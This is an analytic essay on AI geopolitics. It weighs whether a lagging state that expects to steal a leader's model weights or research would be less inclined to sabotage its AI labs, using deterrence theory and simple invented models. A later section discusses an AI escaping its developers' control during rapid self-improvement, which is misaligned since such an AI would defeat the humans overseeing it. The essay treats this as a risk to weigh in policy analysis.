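# Does the expectation of stealing a rival's AI technology reduce the incentive to sabotage it?

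## What a rival could steal from an AI lab, and why it might attack one instead

A state that is behind a rival in an important technology can rely on its own research to catch up, steal the rival's work, or sabotage it. Sabotage slows the leader down but leaves the laggard no more capable than before. A state can easily combine these options, since the same intelligence services often handle both theft and sabotage. It might copy a rival's designs for years before deciding to disrupt the programme that produced them.

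A few American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. If AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research, a lead of a few months could quickly become very large, so a laggard has to decide what it would do before that happened. Some writers on strategy have suggested that a laggard expecting to steal the leader's models will feel little need to attack the companies that make them.

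### What there is to steal

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up most of a current AI model. Developers set these numbers by training, which means running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Training takes a great deal of compute (chips and the data centres that house them), but the finished weights fit in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without having paid for the training.

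However, most of the knowledge that went into the model is not in the file. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture (the layout of its parts) but little else about how its developers made it. The thief therefore gets a working copy of one model, while the leader goes on to train a better one. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its company's internal documents, because the thief could question the model about them. He also suspects that anyone able to copy the weights has probably taken many of the written secrets too. He sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, since a laggard could use the copy for the same purpose.

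A laggard may want the leader's algorithmic insights more than its current model. These insights are the ideas and methods behind the model, such as how to select the data, which training techniques get more out of the same chips, and which expensive experiments failed. A stolen document or a conversation with an employee can reveal them. They also keep some of their value after the leader's current model is out of date, because they help in building the next one.

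Some of what a good laboratory knows is never written down. An engineer who has managed many large training runs may see early that one is going wrong without being able to explain how they can tell. This tacit knowledge spreads mostly when a rival hires the people who have it or when they move home. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list returnees alongside espionage among the American sources of Chinese AI capability. A thief without tacit knowledge can hold the weights or the recipes and still struggle with absorption, the work of turning stolen material into their own capability.

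Distillation differs from stealing weights. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It never touches the stronger model's weights, and ordinary customer access can be enough. The result is a new model that imitates the stronger one, usually imperfectly, whereas a thief of weights has the original. Distillation also depends on the owner letting outsiders use the model, and the owner can obstruct it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that American countermeasures have since helped to delay the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.AI (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese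 AI model development*, 2026).

### Why a laggard might attack

Sabotage here means any deliberate disruption of a rival's AI work, from covert interference to open force. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranks these attacks roughly by severity. His list runs from cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, through unattributed physical damage and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He thinks the likelihood drops steeply as severity increases. He considers an attack significant if it delays the leader by at least six months.

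Sabotaging a rival's model does not improve one's own, so a laggard's reason for doing it must lie in what it expects to happen next. A state makes a preventive attack now because it expects to be weaker later. In AI, the fear of being weaker later takes two forms.

One reason a rival might attack is the fear that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of dominance. A state might acquire AI-enabled weapons that let it subdue others in most conflicts while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Or it might reach a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance itself, for example because AI had made it possible to find every hidden missile submarine. Only the monopoly would put a nuclear-armed rival wholly at the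 leader's mercy. Delaney is not sure that a monopoly is achievable, because governments can keep nuclear command systems off any network and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. But he takes the danger seriously, because AI systems that do AI research could widen a small initial lead very fast. He stresses that the size of the lead matters, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme.

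The other fear is that the leader will build an AI that its makers cannot control. Such a system would threaten every state, including the one that built it, and the laggard would consider it about as bad as a rival's victory. The size of the gap between leader and laggard matters much less in this case, and stealing a copy of the system would do little to protect the laggard.

### The MAIM thesis

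Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. From the two fears they derive a theory of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares to attack another because the retaliation would destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, and a state that foresaw this would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. They want to make this deterrence more stable with measures such as a clearly communicated escalation ladder and data centres far from cities. They also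 want labs to guard their weights, chiefly against terrorists and other rogue actors.

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as leader and China as laggard. China would have to expect that an American monopoly on superintelligence would strip it of nearly all its power, China would have to respond with sabotage, and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. In his own judgement, these steps have probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which multiply to about 25 per cent. One reason he doubts that China would attack is that it may trust itself to be a fast follower, a laggard that stays close behind by copying what the leader has shown to work. If AI progress is fairly gradual, or if China can keep stealing poorly guarded weights even while AI is speeding up its own development, the United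 States would never gain a large lead for China to attack over. But Delaney adds that China's shortage of compute might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models.

### How far behind China is in late 2026

In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that the leading American AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

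To measure such a lead on a single scale, the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It then finds when an American model first reached a given Chinese model's score. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

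The same calculation gives a gap of six months for a recent model, as a commenter worked out under Abu Baker's *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and it scores 162 on Epoch's scale. The first model to beat that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April.

That figure is approximate because companies release models in jumps, so two models rarely have the same score. An evaluator can count from the next American model above the Chinese score, which makes the lag look too short, or from the next one below, which makes it look too long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models and compare those. The calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the model above, so the lag on a smooth trend would be somewhat longer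 than six months.

The measured gap depends more on the choice of test than on the arithmetic. On a different index, the same Kimi model matched an American model's level within 93 days, about half the lag on Epoch's scale, while on another it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, caused some alarm in July when it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a text ranking by Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Axios ran the story as *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American government testing institutes then tried the model on hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5,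 according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The hacking result is surely more informative to a defence ministry than the Arena ranking.

Other official estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the American institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier across a range of benchmarks. The British institute tested only hacking ability and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier, as Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026). Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

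Reports that give the gap as a percentage are harder to use because they compare scores and do not show how long a laggard would need to catch up, which is what matters to a government deciding whether to wait. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, puts the gap at around 3 per cent, and a Stanford report quoted by Futurism put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March.

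Six months is a fair central estimate of China's lag, and most of the careful estimates lie between four and nine. The lag may soon grow, since new American chip rules and blocks on distillation have led to warnings of a gap of up to nine months, as in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). These estimates compare released models, so they leave out whatever a laboratory is still keeping to itself, which may be what a thief would most want. They also already include the effects of copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide China's capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the second part. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory"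 if China can absorb most of it overnight by such means. He thinks the lead that counts is in compute, which he puts at about nine to one.

### The claim

The claim being tested is that a laggard becomes less likely to sabotage the leader's AI work because it is confident it can steal the leader's technology.

No study has directly tested whether expecting to steal a rival's AI technology reduces the incentive to sabotage it, so the evidence has to come from arguments about incentives, from older technologies and from what is known about AI laboratories now. The claim would be stronger if theft had closed earlier technological gaps within months, since the gap between China and the United States is now a matter of months. It would be stronger still if states with good access to a rival's secrets had held back from an attack that they had the means and motive to make, and their officials had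 given the expected theft as a reason. Restraint alone proves little, because a state may also hold back for fear of retaliation. The claim would be weaker if thieves had often obtained the designs and stayed years behind anyway, or if states had attacked programmes that their spies had already penetrated. Whatever the record of theft, the claim would fail for a laggard whose main fear was that the leader would lose control of its AI.

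## The argument that a rival who can steal has less reason to attack

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that agreed about who would win should both prefer a settlement that gave each roughly what it could expect from fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that a state whose power is rising can offer its rival generous terms today but cannot bind itself to honour them once it is stronger, because no authority stands above states to enforce the deal. This is called a commitment problem, and the argument that theft reduces the incentive to attack builds on it.

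A state with a rising rival may do better to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that it would be attacking to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and need not fear an invasion. It may attack even when the two states agree on the balance of power and understand each other's aims perfectly. He gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders ran serious risks of war partly because Russia's army was growing. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have promised not to, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

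*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on much the same reasoning. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier promise, because by definition nobody could punish it. The post estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain such an advantage. Rivals could accept the superintelligence if its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone.

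### How large a shift it takes

Fearon put the argument into a formal model, which shows how much of the shift theft would have to cancel. Call the rising state the leader and the other the laggard. In each period the leader names a division of whatever the two are disputing. The laggard accepts it or goes to war, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The leader would win a war today with probability p₁, and a war in any later period with the higher probability p₂. Fighting costs the laggard c, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states put on the next period compared with this one. The most the leader can do to keep the peace is to let the laggard have everything today, since it cannot promise anything about tomorrow. Even that is too little if

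δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In words, the laggard attacks when its expected loss of strength is large compared with the cost of war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the whole stake is worth 1 per period, so holding it forever is worth 10. The laggard has an even chance of winning a war now, and the war would cost it 1, so attacking is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the leader's chance of winning will rise to 0.9, a later war would be worth 1 − 1 = 0 to the laggard, and the leader could then demand everything. The laggard attacks because waiting would get it only today's stake, worth 1.

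Suppose the laggard expects to steal enough to hold the leader's later chance down to 0.6. The laggard would then keep three-tenths of the stake in every later period, which makes waiting worth 3.7, but it still attacks. Waiting is better only if the leader's later chance stays below about 0.57, so in this example theft has to undo five-sixths of the shift. A war that cost the laggard more than 4 would deter it without any theft.

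Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power cause all the commitment problems Fearon listed, including preventive war, the temptation to strike first and quarrels over strategic territory. Anything that makes such a shift smaller or slower should therefore reduce the risk of war.

Fearon writes that the commitment problem may go away if states can reliably transfer the sources of military power between them, and that a rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. He thinks European diplomats once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let the other powers make gains of their own. Karl Mueller considers a similar idea for AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays written for RAND, an American research organisation,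 and Perry World House, a university centre. His options for dissuading a rival from attacking AI projects include rewards for restraint, such as technology-sharing agreements.

Theft can be seen as a transfer that the leader never agreed to. It has an advantage over a treaty because the laggard does not have to trust the leader to keep sharing its technology. But Fearon's condition is that the transfer must be reliable, and the leader may improve its security enough to stop future thefts.

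### Why the chance of copying matters

In Fearon's model, both states know when power will shift and by how much. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, make the shift uncertain. Two states bargain while a new military technology is spreading, and in every period each has some chance of acquiring it that depends partly on its skill at espionage. Where one side already has the technology, Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. States in the model act on their expectations, so they may attack when no shift is coming or hold off when a large one is. By the same logic, a laggard that expected its spies to succeed would have less reason to attack, even if they were going to fail.

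The attacks in the model are all-out wars, which are very different from tampering with a data centre. However, Bas and Coe say that a limited attack, meant only to delay the other side's acquisition, would happen for the same reasons, so the argument can carry over to sabotage.

If only one state has the technology, it is the one tempted to attack, to stop its rival from getting it too. Bas and Coe use the example of the Musket Wars in New Zealand. Early in the nineteenth century, Maori tribes that had obtained guns from European traders made war on tribes that had none, knowing that the traders would soon reach those tribes as well. In a situation like that, a likely theft gives the leader more reason to attack, and it doesn't restrain the laggard, which had no reason to attack in the first place.

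The laggard's motive to attack arises earlier, when neither side has the technology but one is likelier to get it first. Bas and Coe think Egypt may have been in that position in 1967, when Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon, although historians dispute how much this contributed to the war that year. AI is now at a similar stage, since nobody has superintelligence and the United States is the most likely to build it first.

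At this stage, theft reduces the laggard's reason to attack by making the race less lopsided. Suppose the leader would win a war half the time if both sides or neither had the technology, 90 per cent of the time if it alone had it, and 10 per cent of the time if only the laggard did. Suppose also that the leader has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring the technology in the next period and the laggard has none. The laggard then expects the leader's odds of victory to rise by 12 percentage points. If stolen work gives the laggard a 20 per cent chance of acquiring the technology too, the expected rise falls to 4 points. These numbers are invented, but the formula is Bas and Coe's.

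In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what might push states into preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. According to a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect "rapid changes and ...".

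The expectation of theft mainly weakens the assumption that the leader's advantage would be durable. A laggard that expects to have a copy within months can accept the other assumptions behind the case for attacking and still see less reason to attack.

### A stolen model keeps the laggard in the race

The best-known statement of the argument as applied to AI is Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 reply to the MAIM thesis, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MAIM depends on superintelligence putting one state far ahead of all the others, and they doubted that it would. One of their reasons was theft, alongside gradual progress and well-protected nuclear arsenals. They wrote that China very likely could steal a model at the time if it wanted to, and that this might keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. They added that large advances in AI-enabled hacking or cyberdefence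 could change this.

This argument is directly about how dangerous a leader would be. It extends to sabotage because a laggard that does not expect to be dominated has little reason to risk a war to stop the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the losers may catch up in time.

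Even a defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, agrees that there is less incentive to sabotage if both sides are highly confident that the gap between them will stay small throughout the development of AI. The commenter adds, however, that automated research might widen it, and suggests that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. I think this last point is the strongest reason to expect theft and sabotage to be substitutes, at least for a state that cares mostly about the size of the gap.

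In his later article, Delaney places the fast-follower objection under the second of his three steps, that China resorts to sabotage. His figures for the first two steps together give a 42 per cent chance of sabotage that delays the United States by six months or more.

It is hard to say how much of the doubt in the second step comes from theft. Delaney lists fast-following alongside the fear of escalation, the lack of clear red lines and how far strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie outside current norms. In explaining his 60 per cent estimate, he mentions only that China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. If confidence in theft halved that estimate to 30 per cent, the chance of serious sabotage would fall from 42 per cent to 21, and his overall figure for MAIM from 25 to about 13.

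He also suggests in an aside that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. This supports the argument, since a stolen model is worth less to a country without the chips and engineers to exploit it. Russia would therefore give up less by attacking the rival it could steal from.

### What the thief would lose by attacking

A state that relies partly on a rival's research has a reason to let that research continue. If sabotage stops the leader's next model, the laggard cannot steal it. The laggard would probably also lose some of its access, because the leader would respond to an attack by searching its networks, questioning its staff and restricting what outsiders could see. Distillation would become harder too if the attack disabled the data centres that answer customers' questions.

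Sabotaging the leader's AI leaves a laggard with less to steal, which matters most if the laggard wants better AI for its own economy and army. It would matter much less to a laggard that cares only about its position relative to the leader, since that laggard wants the leader to stall. The argument also fails once the laggard has stolen everything it expects to need.

Spies also supply information, which may calm a state that is behind even if they never steal anything usable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* suggests that in a secret race without effective spying, each side would have to assume that the other was at least as far along as itself, and might begin to consider drastic moves outside the race. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says that a state with spies in its rival's leading project would have a decent idea of the rival's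 capabilities and plans, but concedes that learning more might make the state more worried.

### A simple model

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It puts the argument in one line to show what the argument depends on.

Let L be the laggard's loss if the leader's advantage stands. Let s be the chance that theft works in time, and a the share of the danger that the stolen material removes. If the laggard waits, theft fails with probability 1 − s and leaves the whole loss L. With probability s it succeeds and leaves (1 − a)L. The expected loss is

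(1 − s)L + s(1 − a)L = (1 − sa)L

Now let q be the chance that sabotage works, in which case it removes the remaining danger, and let C be what the laggard would suffer in retaliation whether it works or not. The laggard attacks if

q(1 − sa)L > C, which is the same as sa < 1 − C/(qL)

The product sa is the share of the danger that the laggard expects theft to remove, and the right-hand side is the share at which the laggard no longer wants to attack. With L = 100, q = 0.5 and C = 20, the right-hand side is 0.6.

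| L | s | a | Danger left after expected theft | Gain from attacking | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 20 | Attack |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 76 | 38 | 20 | Attack |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28 | 14 | 20 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 280 | 140 | 20 | Attack |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 200 | 100 | 20 | Attack |

In the second and third rows, the laggard has the same spies and the same 80 per cent chance of success. The rows differ only in what it can do with the stolen material, and that is enough to change its decision.

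Raising the stakes to 1,000 moves the threshold to 0.96. An 80 per cent chance of stealing a perfect copy would then fail to deter the laggard, because it would still retaliate to avoid the remaining 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The prospect of theft therefore restrains a laggard less as its potential loss grows, provided the cost of retaliation, C, stays at 20. If C rose to 200 along with the stakes, the threshold would drop back to 0.6.

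The expectation of theft also makes no difference if the threat of retaliation is enough by itself to deter an attack. In the third row of the table, the laggard gains 14 from attacking with theft and 50 without it. It would never attack if it stood to lose more than 50 from retaliation, and would attack either way if it stood to lose less than 14. The expected theft changes its decision only when the loss is between those figures.

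Let F be what the laggard would lose if a successful attack ended its supply of technology to steal. The laggard then attacks only if q(1 − sa)L > C + qF. In the second row, where theft alone was not enough to prevent an attack, the laggard would wait if F were more than 36. A laggard that gets modest but steady benefits from stealing might therefore hold back even though each theft removes little of the danger.

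The model assumes the quantities are independent, although the access that helps a laggard steal may also help it sabotage. It also allows only one decision, whereas a real government could wait a few months and reconsider.

### What evidence bears on each quantity

L depends on how much a leader in AI could do to a nuclear-armed rival. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to make such a rival safe to invade. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons keep it quite secure from invasion. If Fearon is right, L is nearer 100 than 1,000. But governments act on what they believe about the technology, as Mueller's essay points out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect espionage to make any advantage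 short-lived, but warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Estimates of q differ widely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. Delaney is less sceptical in a later article, because compute is still concentrated in fairly few places and rebuilding would take time. Past attacks on nuclear programmes are the best check on both views because they show how long such attacks delayed the victim.

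The victims' responses to those attacks also bear on C. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack on the United States. Such a response would make C enormous. But Mueller observes that many forms of sabotage could remain covert, and a state that cannot tell who attacked it will find it hard to retaliate.

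The evidence for s comes from known thefts and from how well AI companies protect their weights and ideas. The "in time" part of the definition is harder to judge, because a theft that takes a year may be fast enough while progress is steady but far too slow once automated research has begun.

The longest record for estimating a comes from the Soviet Union and East Germany, which stole designs for decades and varied greatly in what they managed to build from them. With AI, a also depends on compute. If Parrack's ratio of nine to one is about right, China could run a perfect copy of an American model and still get much less work out of it than the Americans do. Its s could then be close to 1 while its a was nearer 0.3 than 0.9, and in the table a laggard attacks at 0.3 and waits at 0.9. For a laggard whose main fear is an AI that nobody can control, a is close to zero however good its spies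 are.

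## The argument that theft is not enough to remove the motive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American project to build superintelligence would face a dilemma. If rivals can spy on the project, they may keep pace with it, and if they cannot, the project may provoke a military attack. The first half of the dilemma is the argument that theft reduces a lagging rival's motive for sabotage. But a rival with excellent spies could still fall behind, and one that kept up could still fear what the leader was building.

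### When research speeds up

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the United States or China would get far ahead, partly because the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of months would grow in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. AI companies are planning for such a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

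Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, which would be ten times today's pace. A rival six months behind would then be missing as much progress as now takes five years. If the rival stole a model two months after the leader finished it, the copy would already be behind by 20 months of progress at today's pace.

| Leader's pace, compared with today | What a six-month lag amounts to | How far behind a two-month-old copy is | Oldest copy that keeps the gap at today's six months |
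|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 60 months | 20 months | 18 days |

A thief whose newest copy was never more than two months old could keep the gap at its present size through a threefold speed-up. To do the same through a tenfold speed-up, it would need a copy that was never more than about 18 days old.

Whether five years of progress would be decisive depends on what the leader did with it. Researchers at OpenAI imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, giving the world capabilities by 2040 that nobody expected until much later. Nuclear powers rely on the sea to hide their missile submarines, so a lead in undersea sensing would worry them more than a lead in chatbots. The Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which discusses a scenario of very fast AI progress,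 suggests that if America were on course to reach superintelligence even three months before China, China might consider something as dramatic as strikes on American data centres. The same fear might also lead to a deal.

The best reply, from Delaney, is that theft could continue during the speed-up. Each new copy would also make the laggard's own research faster. Suppose the leader works at ten times today's pace and the laggard, using its latest stolen model, works at six times. The gap then grows by four months of today's progress for each month between thefts, compared with nine months if the laggard still worked at today's pace.

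This reply needs the speed-up to last long enough for spies to do their work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage. That would also leave time for theft. They add that security at most labs is lax enough for well-resourced states to get at their information, which helps thieves as much as saboteurs. So their case that sabotage is feasible also gives considerable support to the view they are arguing against, at least until the labs improve their security.

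If MIRI is right about the speed of recursive self-improvement, theft and sabotage would both come too late. A laggard that foresaw this would have to decide whether to attack before that process began, while its spies were still stealing fairly recent models and the case for attacking looked weakest.

### A copy without the chips

How fast a laggard can work with a stolen model depends on its compute. With a ninth of the leader's chips, Parrack's rough ratio for China, a thief could run about a ninth as many AI researchers and would have fewer chips for their experiments. Its research would be less than nine times slower, because extra compute brings diminishing returns, but it would fall further behind between thefts however good its copies were. Hendrycks and Khoja think a leader's greatest advantage would be the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, rather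 than any particular weapon. Stealing a model gives little of that ability to a state that is short of chips.

A laggard's shortage of chips could keep it behind the leader even if AI development came to need fewer of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually allow developers to advance the frontier without big data centres. That would help a laggard reach any given level of capability, but the leader would benefit from the same improvements and could use its extra chips to go further.

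Mueller's essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues offers a better reply, that the laggard may not be trying to match the leader's research. He describes a China that is content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology afterwards. Such a government might see an attack as counterproductive, but it would presumably make spying to collect the results of American research a priority. Mueller assumes that AGI will take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces, which would give a follower time to copy it and put it to work. But running AI across an economy also takes a great many chips, which weakens this reply.

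*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that America's rivals might regard its dominance as temporary, because they would eventually catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage. Until then, they would need to trust the United States not to threaten their survival. Theft could shorten that period, but it might still last for years for a state that must also build up its own chip industry.

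### The fear that nobody will control the AI

A state that is behind in AI may worry more about whether the leader can control its AI than about how the leader will use it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest during a recursion, when AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with little human oversight. Even allies of the leading state would have good reason to be alarmed. Theft would not remove this danger, because a second government running a stolen copy would create another chance for an AI to escape control.

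The simple model of the laggard's choice needs one more term to include this. Let M be the loss the laggard expects from the leader's AI escaping control, and suppose that successful sabotage would prevent it. Theft does nothing to reduce M, so the laggard attacks if

q[(1 − sa)L + M] > C

In the earlier example, with L = 100, q = 0.5, C = 20 and sa = 0.72, the laggard preferred to wait because theft had reduced its gain from attacking to 14, which is less than C. If M is 20, the gain becomes 0.5 × (28 + 20) = 24, which is more than C, so the laggard attacks.

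The laggard would attack if M were above 12. Delaney says that an escaped superintelligence would be no better for China than American dominance, which puts the loss from an escape at about 100 in this example. The laggard would then attack if it thought the chance of escape was greater than 12 per cent. Even if it were certain of stealing a perfect copy (sa = 1), it would attack if it thought the chance was greater than 40 per cent.

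M is also likely to be high when stolen copies go out of date quickly. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, and that fast improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A race makes this worse by encouraging states to move resources from control research to capabilities research. Fast AI progress would therefore weaken the restraining effect of theft and also give the laggard a second reason to attack.

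However, M depends on what the laggard's government believes. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Complacency could make them underestimate the risk of a rogue AI, but it may also make them less likely to start a preventive war. A serious incident at a leading lab could change their minds quickly.

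A government that did take the danger seriously would also have reason to prefer a deal. Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. This makes sense because a laggard that attacked the leader and then kept racing to superintelligence would have replaced one source of M with another. The fear of losing control gives the laggard a reason to threaten an attack while offering a bargain, so it would not necessarily lead to a surprise attack.

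### Not knowing whether the theft will work

Even a laggard with a good record of theft cannot be sure of succeeding during a speed-up, when theft matters most and it might need several successes in a row. If it needs four thefts to stay close, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, its chance of managing all four is about 41 per cent. If the four copies together would have removed nine-tenths of the danger, theft removes only 37 per cent of it in expectation. The laggard's gain from attacking is then about 32 even with M at zero, so it attacks.

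The assumption that each theft succeeds or fails independently is doubtful. A spy who is well placed for the first theft is probably well placed for the next, so a run of successes is more likely than calculated. But if the leader discovers the spy, all later thefts may fail. Discovery is perhaps most likely once the leader has realised how valuable its models are and started to guard them properly.

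The laggard may also not know which advances it lacks. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to a rival's progress because better algorithms or training methods may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, built with far fewer resources than comparable American models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, and intelligence services have many labs to watch. Arnold worries about missing a real breakthrough and about false alarms, such as mistaking a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the owner only wants to offer cloud computing.

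Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that they have a much harder time telling which algorithms are running inside, especially if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. A thief might therefore have last month's model without knowing that the leader has a much better one. According to MIRI, even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after training it.

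Arnold thinks a frightened government that saw signs of a rival's coming breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking. If it feared permanent domination more than retaliation, it might attack on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into attacking too early, but say any race to superintelligence has this problem and that their proposed transparency measures would reduce it. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, also thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival.

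Others expect uncertainty to hold governments back. The RAND researcher's essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point to attack. Patell and Guest note that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Enough doubt could keep the rival from war. A government that is unsure of the danger therefore has reason to wait, but one that is unsure whether theft will work has more reason to attack. The risk of attack would be highest if a laggard got clearer evidence of a breakthrough just as it lost access to the lab that made it.

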